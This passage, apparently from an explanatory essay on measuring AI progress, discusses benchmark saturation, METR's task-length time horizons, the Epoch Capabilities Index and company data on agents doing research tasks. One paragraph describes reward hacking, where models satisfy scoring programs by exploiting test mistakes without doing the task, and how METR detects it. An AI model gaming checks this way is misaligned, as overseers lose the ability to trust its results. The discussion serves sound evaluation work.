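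Effective compute raises the same issue. Ord points out that much recent progress comes from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. In areas without such checks, performance might level off even if effective compute were unlimited.

### Why percentage scores flatten

The ceiling on a fixed test distorts the curve long before scores reach it, as a small model of test scores shows. Suppose that capability rises by exactly one unit a year, and that a benchmark turns it into a score by the formula

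score = 1 / (1 + e^(D − C))

where C is the model's capability and D is the difficulty of the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Starting two units below that level, annual scores would be 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gains grow from 15 points to 23 and then shrink to 3, although the underlying progress never changes.

These scores follow an S-curve, which is almost exponential at the start. At six, five and four units below the benchmark's difficulty, the scores are 0.25%, 0.67% and 1.8%, each about 2.7 times the last. So if progress is steady, a newly released hard benchmark can show rapid compounding growth in the same year that an old one shows a plateau.

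Scores still plateau when underlying progress speeds up. If capability started level with the benchmark and then gained one, two, four and eight units in successive years, the scores would be 50%, 73%, 95%, 99.9% and almost exactly 100%. Judged by the scores alone, progress would seem to nearly stop, even though its speed was doubling each year.

Converting percentages back into odds of success removes the ceiling, and taking the logarithm of those odds would recover the straight line in the first example, but only if the benchmark follows the assumed formula. Real benchmarks contain whatever questions their designers chose, and a cluster of similar questions can make the score jump when models learn a single skill. *General capability* objects on these grounds to treating any such conversion as a true unit, since a different formula might fit the scores equally well and space the models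 differently.

### Conclusions that survive a change of scale

A change of scale that keeps better systems above worse ones does not affect claims about timing, such as the date a model first beat the human champion, or the claim that one company's models reach each level six months after another's.

Squaring a quantity changes its growth exponent but keeps it on the same side of 1. If one analyst measures A, which has a growth exponent of p, and another measures the square of A, the second finds an exponent of 1 + (p − 1)/2, so 1.5 becomes 1.25. Any singularity falls on the same date in both measures, and an exponential stays exponential, with half the doubling time.

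Taking a logarithm changes a curve's shape more drastically. It turns an exponential into a straight line and a double exponential into an ordinary exponential, so a superexponential curve may no longer be superexponential on the new scale. A hyperbola, however, keeps its singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. If A = 1/(1 − t), then A reaches 100 at t = 0.99 and 10,000 at t = 0.9999, while its natural logarithm reaches only 4.6 and 9.2, but both go to infinity at t = 1.

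Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. A singularity in one is then a singularity in the other, so an analyst looking for a singularity can use either a measure or its logarithm. Tasks per failure and reliability are not similar, because reliability cannot exceed 100%. Similar measures can still differ in whether their growth is exponential, linear or accelerating.

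A sudden break in a trend is more likely than a gradual bend to remain when the scale changes. If progress abruptly doubles in speed on one scale, it also abruptly doubles in speed on any smooth rescaling. But the scale itself may have a break. METR's task set combines short software tasks with longer ones, and *General capability* suggests that the longer tasks separate models more sharply. Steady progress would then appear to speed up when models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. The essay raises a related possibility for the Epoch index, which added many new reasoning benchmarks at about the time that reasoning models arrived, but it says the evidence is far from conclusive.

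Acceleration can also be expressed in time instead of capability. Ord imagines AI speeding up research tenfold, so that each year brings a decade of human-only progress. This comparison holds on every scale because it measures how long the same stretch of progress takes with and without AI. Progress in 2023 and progress in 2026 cover different stretches, so comparing their lengths requires a scale.

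### Choosing a scale and checking the result

Anyone who claims that AI is "improving exponentially" should say what they are counting and why that count suits the question, because there is no exponential growth of capability in general. A company that pays someone to repair each failed task saves the same amount whenever the error rate falls by one percentage point, so the error rate is a natural scale for its budget. A company that wants an AI agent to run overnight without supervision has more reason to count tasks per failure. Similarly, some economic models of recursive self-improvement measure computational efficiency, because doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Ord notes that these models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leave out gains in intelligence.

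Familiar cases can also help test a scale. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was about 1.3 doublings. *General capability* treats the implausible size of the first figure as a reason to doubt that capability is proportional to time horizon, and suggests that people's own completion times may rise exponentially as tasks get harder for them. If so, exponential growth in time horizons would partly reflect how people work. *General capability* also gives the opposing view, that time is the right measure and intuition compresses it, much as hearing compresses loudness.

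The analyst should repeat the comparison on at least one other reasonable scale. If a trend bends upwards when plotted in hours but is straight on a logarithmic scale, the analyst should report the doubling time and whether it has changed. If the trend bends upwards on both scales, it is safer to call it "accelerating", though it could still be straight on a third. For decisions about particular risks, *General capability* recommends arguing from specific quantities instead of general capability. Someone worried about AI and cybersecurity, for instance, could track the number of incidents and the price of insurance against them.

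## Task-length measurements: METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons measure the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, in human working time, usually at a 50% success rate, although METR also reports horizons at 80%. The models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and METR has since changed the tasks and corrected the statistics. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, called METR's time-horizon chart the most famous in AI and thought it might soon be obsolete.

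### From timed tasks to a curve

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks that a computer could score. The shortest 66 were single steps of software work lasting 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97, mostly from a collection called HCAST, took people between one minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. The remaining seven, from a benchmark called RE-Bench, were eight-hour problems in machine-learning research.

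METR hired professionals with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and timed them on the tasks. They had no background knowledge of each problem and worked with much the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours instead of two and a half. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

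Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, using a scaffold, which is a program that lets a model run commands and see the results. METR recorded each attempt as a success or a failure. If a task gave a graded score, the model had to match a human standard to succeed.

The next step was to fit a logistic curve to each model's results:

probability of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 67% on a 30-minute task, 33% on a two-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. The fitted h and β are the values that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. The fit gives less weight to each task in a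 family of similar ones, so four related tasks count as much as two unrelated ones.

METR estimates the uncertainty in h by bootstrapping. It randomly resamples task families, then tasks within them, then attempts, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting values of h form the confidence interval. A wide interval means that the estimate depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite.

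Finally, METR plots the time horizons of record-setting models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

A model's chance of success can vary from task to task even when its overall success rate is 50%. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

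### How fast the horizon has doubled

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). The trend ran from GPT-2, which managed two-second tasks in 2019, to o3, which reached about 110 minutes in April 2025. The 80% time horizon was four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same pace, doubling every 204 days. o3 was clearly above the trend line, and Kwa and colleagues thought that progress might have sped up in 2024, although they had only seven record-setting models from that period.

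METR trusted the slope more than any single horizon because the errors affect all models together. If the suite contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long. If all the horizons were ten times too long, models would reach each level 3.3 doublings later than the chart shows, a delay of almost two years, but the doubling time would be the same.

The choice of tasks can affect the slope too. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the SWE-bench benchmark, Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled in about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspected that the time estimates for the easiest SWE-bench tasks were too low, which would make older models look weaker and the trend steeper.

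In January 2026, METR released a second version of the suite with 228 tasks. METR had added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or a model could cheat. It then reran 14 of the models. The table gives the doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Record-setting models | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
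| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run doubling time barely changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although no new models had been released. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR attributed the difference to new tasks with a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new suite better, but the shorter doubling time comes from a different test and is not evidence that progress accelerated.

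Within either suite, recent doublings were still faster than the long-run average. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review, puts the doubling time on METR's chart before its November 2026 update at four months. This matches the trend since 2023 and is shorter than the seven months in the 2025 paper. The shorter doubling time fits both a single step to a faster exponential and a growth rate that keeps rising, and telling them apart requires tests on later data.

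METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is 3.8 doublings beyond that. Models would reach it around April 2028 if the horizon doubles every 207 days, or around June 2027 if it doubles every 131 days. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated the long-run trend to a central date of mid-2029.

### The horizons of leading models

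The table shows some of the published values. The figures from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 are the January 2026 estimates, which METR later revised.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
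| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

METR doesn't test every important release. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it had no figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. The chart can therefore miss a record-setting model, which matters when the trend line is based on only 11 such models, as it was in the January revision.

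Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed attempts to see what had changed between models. In 12 of 31 sampled failures, an early version of GPT-4 got stuck repeating an action that had already failed. OpenAI's later o1 did so in 2 of 32. Its most common problem was giving up too early, though the tasks it failed were also harder.

The horizon sometimes grew faster than METR's staff expected. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), she wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours two and a half months after Opus 4.5 reached five. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, and METR's later analysis supports her caution.

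### Why 12 hours could be 7

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. METR's fitting program included a penalty on large values of β (regularization), which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line later, so its estimated horizon is too long. Removing the penalty in March 2026 lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and Opus 4.6's to 11 hours 59 minutes.

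After finding this mistake, METR checked how much its other choices mattered. It removed the 34 tasks whose statements and solutions were public. Most models' time horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench tasks. On four of the five public RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them. A more likely explanation is that Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimization problems, and a few of them can add nearly five hours to its horizon.

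The curve is also sensitive to results on easy tasks. Under the logistic formula, a strong model is almost certain to finish a task of a few minutes, so an occasional careless failure flattens the whole curve. As an experiment, METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

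With the real results, the 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. The earlier ratio was about a fifth, and the difference matters a lot to anyone who wants reliable work from the model. The lower ratio also shows that part of the 12-hour estimate came from the shape of the fitted curve. METR compared several curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the model's results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, and it puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at roughly 8 hours 20 minutes.

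Errors in the human times make the estimates more uncertain. By comparing repeated attempts at the same task, METR estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of the task's typical length. Researchers' own guesses are a little worse, with 80% within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the tasks that appear longest. A rough correction for this reduced the standard estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

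All these alternatives lie inside the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. They have little effect on the long-run trend, since a 36% error is less than one doubling and the series has doubled many times. The average doubling time between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 would be about 5 months instead of about 4.5.

Whether progress appears to be accelerating depends heavily on the estimate used for Opus 4.6. With the January estimate for GPT-5 and the standard one for Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 3.4 months over the six months between the two models. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 38 minutes, each doubling took about 5.5 months. Only the faster rate would suggest that progress was speeding up. METR's Tom Cunningham raised a similar concern about 2025: because people have not been timed on most of the long tasks, a consistent error in estimating how long those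 tasks take people could distort the apparent acceleration.

### The top of the suite

The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and METR has human completion times for only five of them. No task is longer than 30 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR can no longer determine that length from the data, and the upper end of the confidence interval can exceed the length of any task in the suite.

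METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which is why it gives only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview. A 20-hour horizon can't be told apart from a 60-hour one, so an apparent plateau or jump in that range would not be evidence about the growth curve.

Models can make this worse by cheating, which means satisfying the scoring program without doing what the task asks, for instance by exploiting a mistake in the test. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to find signs of it in the records, and several people then review the suspicious attempts and change the scores where necessary. These decisions strongly affect the results for the longest tasks, because there are only 31 of them and a model attempts each one six times.

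### Whose time, and which tasks

A task's measured length depends on who does it. METR timed professionals who were new to each project, as a new employee or freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on coding work from METR's own projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. AI performance was in line with what the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the staff's times would predict. On that evidence, a task rated at four hours might take someone who knows the project well 13 to 48 minutes.

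For the longer tasks, METR estimated task length using only the 286 of 558 attempts in which its professionals succeeded. In a reply to critics published by METR, Thomas Kwa explained that people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length. Treating each failure as a sign that the task takes longer would have increased the length estimates and raised the horizons. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would have increased the estimates by about 25%. Applying one rule consistently matters more for the trend than choosing the best rule.

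Time horizons differ much more between subjects. According to Kwa, models' horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require seeing and using a computer screen. He estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A single time horizon for "AI" therefore describes performance in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, though METR found similar exponential trends in other fields.

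The time a task takes people also isn't always a good guide to how hard it is for AI. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord points out that some simple spatial reasoning problems are hard for AI, while some tasks that would take people extremely long are easy for it. Across METR's whole suite, however, the logarithm of human time explains about four-fifths of the variation in success rates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, also finds that human time is strongly related to difficulty for AI overall, with a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Human time is a weaker guide on some other sets of tasks. OpenAI found that the price of freelance programming jobs, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, did not predict whether its models could do them. Kwa wrote that he still didn't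 know why.

### Criticisms and METR's replies

The writer Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people from its own circle. METR had already listed many of the ways its tasks differ from real work. Mistakes on them rarely carry a penalty, they impose few limits on resources, and they involve no other people or agents. Because they must be scored automatically, they also leave little room for judgement.

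To test whether messiness affects the trend, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of it, such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as fast on them as on the others. This is fairly good evidence that messiness lowers performance without slowing improvement, at least on tasks that a computer can score. It doesn't show whether the same holds for work that no computer can score, and METR found in a separate study that AI results look substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

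Measurements at AI companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded at 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. A widening gap would undermine METR's conclusions more than a constant one, because it would change the growth rate as well as the starting point.

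Witkin's complaint about the sample is partly right. Most of the people METR timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and Kwa accepts that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. But a group that was faster by the same factor on every task would shorten every horizon by that factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. Adding random errors to the human times also had little effect on the dates Kwa and colleagues predicted. A bias that grows with task length would be more serious, and it is hard to rule out because there are few human times for long tasks.

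Another criticism, made by Ord, is that every task in the suite is checkable and so suits reinforcement learning, which AI companies use to improve models. In this method, a model tries problems repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kwa concedes the point, since a company could train on any task that METR can score automatically. He says a benchmark would need to be more realistic than the companies' own training problems to avoid overestimating real performance, and he considers that hard to achieve.

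Gary Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the Mythos result, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. A task suite that is nearly exhausted at 50% still has room at 80%, and more at 95%. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels, though it has not measured this. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones, since a benchmark with 2% faulty tasks would give every model a 99% horizon of zero. He also accepts that jobs where mistakes are expensive may need success rates above 98% before automating them is worthwhile.

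The 80% horizon is also not a fully independent check, because METR fits one two-parameter curve to all of a model's results. Better performance on long tasks can therefore lower the estimate for reliable work on short ones. Naam's version of the chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, well inside the range METR's suite covers.

### Extending the measurement

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated and that the method would need still longer tasks. Such tasks are expensive to create because METR would have to pay skilled people for days of work on each one. The suite also contains only tasks that can be done alone, whereas projects lasting months usually involve other people. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or do the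 job with no help at all. The suite has no tasks that could test this.

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that doesn't need a longer test. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI and a person buy the same amount of improvement on a problem. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tried the measure on a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. It estimated that a 1% speedup cost about $2,500 of human work, and it gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. The measure has no fixed maximum score, but so far it covers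 only one problem, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

METR extended the time-horizon suite on November 20, 2026, in the update by Kinniment and colleagues, which added more open-ended tasks and others that they estimated would take people far longer than anything in the original suite. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker where a task called for judgement. In one new task, models designed tests of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

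## Composite capability scores and records of real work

By mid-2026 METR's tasks could no longer distinguish between the best models, and they had only ever covered a few kinds of work. Analysts can instead combine many benchmarks into one score, adding harder tests as models master the old ones, or examine the real work that people at AI companies give their systems.

### One scale for models that took different tests

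A model needs results on at least four of more than three dozen benchmarks to get a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025*. Models are rarely tested on the same set of benchmarks, so a plain average would favour those that weren't tested on the hard ones.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the tests and the test-takers together. Each model has an ability, θ. Each item has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which sets how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The chance of success is

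probability = 1 / [1 + e^(−a(θ − b))]

Epoch AI gives this formula for an index of maths questions, where each question is an item. In ECI the items are whole benchmarks, and the score on a benchmark replaces the probability. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce all the scores.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a discrimination of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Model X takes only the easy benchmark and scores 73%, so its ability is 1. Model Y scores 95% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is about 3. Y also scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is about 3 too. Model Z takes only the hard benchmark and scores 27%, so its ability is about 2. Y's two scores therefore place Z about one unit above X, even though X and Z never answered the same question. If the hard benchmark had a discrimination of 2,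 it would separate models more, and models with abilities of 2 and 4 would score 12% and 88% on it instead of 27% and 73%.

ECI's units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A given gain in points multiplies a model's odds of success on any one benchmark by a constant factor. As with chess ratings, a straight line in ECI over time means exponential growth in those odds, and faster-than-exponential growth would bend the line upwards.

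*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, did find a straight line, although its method uses no information about dates or computing power. Epoch AI's summary of the paper compares models of similar ability on the common scale and estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, twice the rate that Genewein and colleagues assumed.

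### Scores and slope

The table shows some of the record-setting models in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The two models that define the scale have no interval.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
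| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The record among reasoning models has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. Among models without reasoning, it rose 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI fits a separate straight line to each group, after comparing that choice with other curves on held-out data.

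Claude Fable 5 still held the record on 1 September, twelve weeks after its release, while the trend line had climbed about three points. This pause is too short to count as a plateau. In the autumn of 2025 the record rose only from 150.0 to 150.3 in two months, then almost five points in the next nine weeks. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model released in early December 2026 is 165 to 175, a width equal to about eight months of progress at the current slope.

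### What saturation does to the index

If Y in the example had scored 98% on the easy benchmark instead of 95%, its ability would be 3.9. The hard benchmark's difficulty would also rise to 3.9, and Z's ability would rise from 2 to 2.9 even though its answers hadn't changed. A few faulty questions could cause this three-point difference. Epoch AI links its scale through many models and benchmarks, so one score matters much less, but scores near a benchmark's maximum still give little information about a model's ability.

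The formula also underrates models that reach a test's real ceiling when that ceiling is below 100%. In an index built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, Epoch AI corrects for this by subtracting the guessing rate from each score and dividing by the gap between the guessing rate and the ceiling. If guessing earns 25% and the ceiling is 95%, a raw score of 81% becomes 80%.

The published intervals widen towards the top, from under 3 points for o1 to more than 6 for Claude Fable 5. This is partly because any error in the size of a unit has a larger effect on scores further from the fixed points at 130 and 150. The rest is probably because few benchmarks still contain questions that the best models get wrong. Re-estimating the index can also change older scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in an earlier Epoch AI release, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and 153.1 in the September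 data, a difference equivalent to less than a month of progress.

A sharp acceleration should still be detectable quickly. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. But the simulated change happened on a single date, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more gradual and need other methods to detect. Any acceleration found this way would also apply mainly to programming and mathematics, where Epoch AI's evidence of acceleration is concentrated.

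### Anthropic's index

Anthropic computes the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index, from public and internal benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote that he could not get a clear explanation of how the two indexes differ. He guessed that Anthropic's includes more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, and that mathematics has more influence on the high end of Epoch AI's.

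In April 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend for its earlier models. That trend had been rising 13.6 points a year, so the gap equals about five months of extra progress. Outside analysts converted the result to Epoch AI's scale and got roughly 161, only 1.4 points above the industry trend and well inside the prediction interval.

The two indexes' figures start from the same Anthropic data, as a commenter on Todd's essay pointed out. They differ largely because they use different comparison groups. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude Opus 4.5 was about four points below the industry line when it came out, and Opus 4.6 was about two points below. A company that catches up with its rivals will show a jump on its own chart even if the industry's record continues along the same line. Opus 4.7, released within days of the Mythos announcement, was only one point above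 Anthropic's old trend.

Anchoring can also cause a mismatch. Todd had heard that Anthropic set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than the June version, to 130. Epoch AI scores the October version at 134.3. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, 15.7 of Epoch AI's points would count as 20. Every gain would then look 27% larger, and a model that belonged at 161 would appear at 164. This kind of mistake makes progress look faster throughout, but it cannot make a linear trend look curved.

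A developer can choose its benchmarks and may have trained its models with some of them in mind. OpenAI's internal version of ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's estimate, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two figures cover different periods, which may explain part of the gap, since Epoch AI's own record scores rose about 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.

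### Converting index points into hours

Analysts have used the indexes to estimate time horizons that METR can't measure. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives the usual rule of thumb that, among models METR has tested, a gain of about five ECI points corresponds to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 ECI points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months.

Before METR had published a figure for Claude Mythos Preview, Todd used the correlation between AECI and METR's results to predict a 50% horizon of around 40 hours and an 80% horizon of around 6 hours. The 40-hour estimate was beyond the range METR could check. METR measured the 80% horizon at 4 hours, more than half a doubling below the prediction.

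Other reasonable inputs give very different answers. Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up 1.86-fold if the change began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon, and Mythos Preview came two months later. With a normal doubling time of three months, the smaller speed-up gives Mythos Preview a horizon of 28 hours, and the larger one gives 87 hours.

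The 6.4-point interval for Claude Fable 5's index score corresponds to a 2.4-fold range in its horizon, even if the five-point rule is exact. The rule may also be inexact for new models. Two quantities that both rise year after year will correlate even when they measure different skills, so a model that gained its points in mathematics could have a much shorter horizon than the rule implies.

The conversion also determines the shape of the horizon curve. If each doubling of the horizon corresponds to the same number of index points, a straight line in the index always becomes exponential growth in the horizon, and an upward bend becomes superexponential growth. Converted horizons therefore add no evidence about the growth curve beyond what the index provides. The same caution applies to Todd's later estimate from AECI, reported by Naam, that the best available models can complete tasks of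 30 to 40 hours.

### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Companies can observe work that no benchmark contains. In September 2026 OpenAI described using an AI agent to review its researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the coding agent succeeded. The analysis excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

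The November update covered tasks that agents completed on their own. OpenAI estimates that between March and October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success depended as much on the type of work as on its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

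Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon, but the chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show a trend. Google concluded in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that AI had not significantly accelerated its AI research from end to end, although some components were becoming automated with people still involved.

### Naam's case against the benchmark charts

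Naam uses these records to argue that the benchmark charts mislead people about what AI can do now and how its abilities will grow. He finds that, at 80% success, AI handles tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Horizons converted from ECI are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's, and the original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100.

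METR and the forecasters behind *AI 2027* had warned of such a gap, as Naam acknowledges. METR found a 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors and staff who knew the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own staff, that difference would explain most of a 33-fold gap and leave a factor of about two to seven. But OpenAI says only that the estimates are the time "a human" would take, and if that means a newcomer, the whole gap remains.

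A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts by five doublings, or about 22 months at the pace implied by the index. Naam claims the gap is widening, based on OpenAI's 80% task length, which grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts and extrapolations implied.

OpenAI's percentages suggest that the growth rate depends heavily on the success level. A rough estimate comes from drawing METR's logistic curve through the percentages for the two task lengths, taken as their geometric midpoints of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The task length at 50% success rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months, close to the benchmark trend. The length at 80% success rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are only indicative because they are extrapolated far below 2.8 hours, but they match Naam's finding that the 80% length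 is short and grows slowly.

A likely reason is that some failures have little to do with task length. If 15% of requests fail because they are ambiguous or run into broken tools, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Better models can then complete much longer tasks half the time, while the length they can complete 80% of the time hardly changes. This is a real limit for someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, and Naam's figure is the relevant one for them. The figure is weaker evidence that the underlying improvement has slowed, and his four-month window is only about as long as one doubling on the benchmark trend.

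METR found that models improved about as fast on messier tasks, which also supports the benchmark growth rate, though only for tasks that a computer can score. The company records are the better guide to the models' level of ability, because they cover the work that would have to speed up for an intelligence explosion to begin.

### When the mix changes

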